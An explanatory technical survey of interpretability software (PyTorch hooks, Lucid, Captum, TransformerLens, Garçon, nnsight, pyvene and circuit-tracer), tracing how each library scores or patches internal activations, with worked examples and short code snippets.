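To score or patch a network's internals, researchers need software that can select one of the thousands of activations a model computes, then save it, take a gradient at it or overwrite it while the model runs. Rules such as RelP's also require holding a value constant in the backward pass. Standard deep-learning software makes these operations awkward because most users need only a model's output or, during training, the gradients of its weights.

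### What a hook does

PyTorch, the most common framework for this research, builds a network out of modules, such as a linear layer or a whole attention layer. A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to a module without editing the model's code. A forward hook runs right after the module computes its output. It can save that output or replace it with a different value for the rest of the network to use. A backward hook runs during the backward pass and receives the gradient at that module.

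Suppose a module outputs 5 and the rest of the network doubles it, so the metric is 10. A forward hook that returns 3 instead changes the metric to 6. Without that change, a forward hook can save the activation, 5, and a backward hook can save the gradient, 2. Their product, activation times gradient, is 10. A forward hook can also hold a value constant by returning a detached copy of it, which acts as a stop-gradient.

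Plain hooks reach only the inputs and outputs of modules. According to the documentation of graphpatch, a small patching library, anyone who wants an intermediate value has to rewrite the model. This often applies to attention weights, because many models compute them in the middle of an attention module.

### Lucid: hidden layers by name

Lucid, the image-generating software released with *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, ran on Google's TensorFlow framework, and its example notebooks also computed scores. Most interpretability research at the time dealt with a network's inputs and outputs because, according to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, those layers have clear meanings. With Lucid, a researcher could select a hidden layer by name, such as "mixed4d", and read its activations.

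One of the Lucid notebooks uses a photograph of a dog and a cat to sort the channels at layer mixed4d into six groups, each containing channels that tend to be active in the same places. It then scores each group by activation times gradient. One group scored 3.75 for "Labrador retriever" and −0.51 for "tiger cat", while another scored −0.53 and 1.18. The result is described in a code comment as a "linear approximation". The scoring function also accepts replacement gradient rules for chosen operations, such as the altered max-pooling rule that Olah's group used.

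Lucid is no longer in development. Its owners have archived the repository, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the last change to February 2023. It never supported TensorFlow 2, according to Lucid's own description.

### Captum: one interface for many scores

Facebook released Captum for PyTorch in 2019. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020), in *Captum*, divide its methods into three families:

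- **Primary attribution** scores the inputs for their effect on the output.
- **Layer attribution** scores every neuron in a hidden layer for its effect on the output.
- **Neuron attribution** scores the inputs for their effect on one hidden neuron.

Captum's developers describe most of its layer and neuron methods as slight modifications of the input methods. For example, the layer version of integrated gradients replaces the input and the baseline in the formula's multiplier with the layer's activations on each. All the methods have the same interface, so a user can switch from one to another by changing a line or two.

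Captum also included a test of the scores, called infidelity. It changes the input by an amount I and compares the drop in output that the scores Φ predict with the actual drop:

infidelity = average of [ I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

For the function 3x₁ + x₁x₂ at (2, 1), the gradient predicts that setting both inputs to zero will lower the output by 10. The actual drop is 8, so the squared error is 4. Researchers similarly compare attribution patching with activation patching to check its accuracy.

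Captum still receives updates, and Anaconda's *captum* record shows one on 17 April 2026. Its current package page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, lists Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later as requirements. Version 0.8.0 added ways to score training examples and improved the scoring of language-model prompts. The release notes also announced the end of Captum Insights, a visual tool for debugging models.

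### TransformerLens: a name for every activation

TransformerLens, now a standard library for mechanistic interpretability, took its main idea from Garçon, a private tool at Anthropic. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described Garçon in a companion to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They needed to experiment on models too large for one computer, where a researcher could not simply attach PyTorch hooks in a notebook. Garçon gave each model named "probe points". A researcher could send a function to any of them to save, summarise or replace the activation there, and could also run backward passes.

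Saving every activation of a large model would take an enormous amount of memory, so Garçon saved only what the researcher asked for. It could also run calculations alongside the model. For instance, a function could find the texts that most activate each neuron by keeping a running top ten while millions of examples passed through. Anthropic came to use Garçon for essentially all its interpretability work, but the code depended on the company's own models.

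After leaving Anthropic, Nanda found the open-source tools for this work frustrating and wrote TransformerLens. In the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda calls the library's hook points "shamelessly inspired" by Garçon's probe points. A hook point is a module that passes its input on unchanged and exists only to give an ordinary PyTorch hook something to attach to. This let Nanda place one at every interesting activation, even inside an attention layer.

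Each hook point has a name. In TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, "blocks.5.attn.hook_q" refers to the query vectors of layer 5, counting from zero. One command runs the model and returns a cache, a dictionary of all its activations under these names. Another runs the model with hooks and then removes them, because a forgotten ablation hook would change the results of later experiments. In the notebook's first example, a hook sets the value vectors of one head in GPT-2 small to zero, and the loss on a sentence rises from 4.00 to 5.45.

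### The same score in both libraries

The pseudocode below computes activation times gradient for the output of the MLP in layer 5. The metric is the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" at the last token.

```
def metric(tokens):
    logits = model(tokens)[:, -1]
    return logits[:, mary] - logits[:, john]
```

In Captum, the method already exists, and the user supplies the metric, the layer and the input:

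```
scorer = LayerGradientXActivation(metric, model.blocks[5].mlp)
scores = scorer.attribute(clean_tokens)
```

In TransformerLens, the researcher saves the activation and the gradient, then multiplies them:

```
name = "blocks.5.hook_mlp_out"
saved = {}

def save_act(value, hook):
    saved["act"] = value

def save_grad(grad, hook):
    saved["grad"] = grad

with model.hooks(fwd_hooks=[(name, save_act)],
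                 bwd_hooks=[(name, save_grad)]):
    metric(clean_tokens).backward()

scores = saved["act"] * saved["grad"]
```

The Captum version is much shorter. But turning the TransformerLens version into attribution patching takes only a cached run on the clean prompt, a switch to the corrupted prompt for the gradient, and a subtraction in the last line, as in the code that Nanda published:

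```
_, clean = model.run_with_cache(clean_tokens)

with model.hooks(fwd_hooks=[(name, save_act)],
                 bwd_hooks=[(name, save_grad)]):
    metric(corrupted_tokens).backward()

scores = (clean[name] - saved["act"]) * saved["grad"]
```

Adding up the scores gives the estimated effect of patching the whole MLP output. To check the estimate with a real patch, the researcher writes one more hook at the same point:

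```
def patch(value, hook):
    return clean[name]

logits = model.run_with_hooks(corrupted_tokens,
                              fwd_hooks=[(name, patch)])
```

### Why input-oriented interfaces suited circuits poorly

Captum can also compute the attribution patching estimate. One setting makes its activation-times-gradient method return the plain gradient, and another method returns a layer's activations, so a user could do the subtraction separately. Captum's layer integrated gradients give the same estimate for a layer directly if the corrupted prompt is the baseline and the only step is taken there.

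An attribution method in Captum takes an input and returns a set of scores, which suits someone who wants to explain a prediction. A circuit researcher usually wants to change an activation and see the effects elsewhere in the network, for example whether patching one head alters where a later head attends. This requires activations from two prompts and access to the rest of the forward pass after the change.

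Captum and circuit analysis also use different units. Captum identifies a layer by its PyTorch module, while circuits contain heads, attention weights and connections between components, which often have no module of their own. Captum's neuron attribution explains an internal neuron directly in terms of the inputs, leaving out the components in between.

### TransformerLens 3 and the cost of a uniform model

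Nanda's design put hook points in the same places in every model, so TransformerLens had to contain its own version of each architecture. Adding an architecture took a lot of work, and any difference from the original could introduce errors. Version 2 launched with roughly two dozen model families.

In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced TransformerBridge in April, which takes a different approach by keeping the original code from Hugging Face, the main distributor of open models, and adding hook points around its parts. At launch, it supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. Larson became the primary maintainer in February 2026, after the previous one stepped back.

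Switching to the new TransformerLens loader can affect scores. The old loader, HookedTransformer, simplified a model's weights by default in ways that preserved its predictions. The new one leaves them unchanged unless the user asks, according to the TransformerLens migration guide. Suppose normalisation doubles an activation a, and the next layer multiplies the result by 3. The old loader would fold both steps into one weight of 6. The output is 6a either way, but with folding the next layer receives a instead of 2a, and the gradient there is 6 instead of 3. Activation times gradient is still 6a, but a plain gradient score doubles. Researchers who compare gradients across versions therefore need to know which weights each version used.

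Existing HookedTransformer code still runs in TransformerLens version 3, but the maintainers plan to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version. According to the library's *Contributing* guide, some of its automatic tests are not in use, so changes to the library need extra manual checking.

### pyvene and nnsight: interventions on other models

Two other libraries don't require rebuilding the model. With pyvene (Wu et al., 2024), a researcher writes a configuration that specifies where and how to intervene. The intervention can have trainable parts, such as the learned directions that *MIB* used to test what an activation represents. With nnsight (Fiotto-Kaufman et al., 2025), the researcher writes ordinary Python inside a marked block, which runs as part of the model's computation.

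In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) group both with TransformerLens as foundations for other interpretability tools. They found that nnsight let their software handle every language model on Hugging Face, though more slowly than TransformerLens. The nnsight developers also run the National Deep Inference Facility, which lets researchers experiment on remotely hosted models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring internal features, included nnsight in its January 2026 update and announced a collaboration with the facility.

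### circuit-tracer: from a prompt to a feature graph

The circuit-tracer library implements the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the circuit-tracer paper. Before its release, outsiders who wanted to draw a circuit of learned features had to combine several libraries. The only one that could find, display and test such circuits required a dataset and a metric, while circuit-tracer needs only a prompt. Hanna and colleagues tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas the largest model in earlier open-source work had two billion.

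Transcoders are often much larger than the model they explain, so circuit-tracer leaves part of them on disk until they are needed. This lets it run a two-billion-parameter model on a free online graphics processor. On Neuronpedia, people can draw graphs for two models without writing code.

To change a feature, the user gives its layer, token position, number and new value. Hanna and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 2B, asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas, which suggests the model identifies the state before its capital. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. Changes this large are good evidence that the features can steer the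 answer, but they do not show how much the features contribute at their normal strength.

By default, circuit-tracer uses HookedTransformer, a class that the developers of TransformerLens plan to remove. The maintainers of circuit-tracer will therefore have to adapt it, rely on nnsight or stay with an older version of TransformerLens.

### Reused code and repeated designs

Several of these libraries reuse earlier code, and their source code or documentation makes this clear:

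| Later software | Earlier software | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Lucent | Lucid | other developers adapted the code for PyTorch |
| Inseq | Captum | imports its attribution methods |
| PnPXAI, from OpenXAI | Captum | wraps its input and layer methods |
| circuit-tracer | TransformerLens or nnsight | extends their model classes |
| TransformerLens 3 | Hugging Face models | wraps the original code |
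| TransformerLens | Garçon | follows its design, as Nanda acknowledges |
| Garçon | PyTorch hooks | borrows the rule for returning a replacement value |

Inseq (Sarti et al., 2023) is the clearest case of attribution code moving into language-model research. For each token a model generates, it scores the contribution of the earlier tokens. The methods it imports from Captum include the layer version of activation times gradient. PnPXAI uses Captum's layer version if the user names a layer, and the input version otherwise.

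The evidence for a link between the two traditions' main libraries is much weaker. Lucid and Garçon both let researchers refer to internal activations by name, and Olah worked on both. But the description of Garçon credits PyTorch's hooks for its convention and does not mention Lucid. Nanda credits Garçon, not Captum, for the design of TransformerLens. Activation times gradient appears in Lucid's notebooks and in Captum, and can be written in a few lines in TransformerLens, but a formula this short is easy to write without copying anyone's code.
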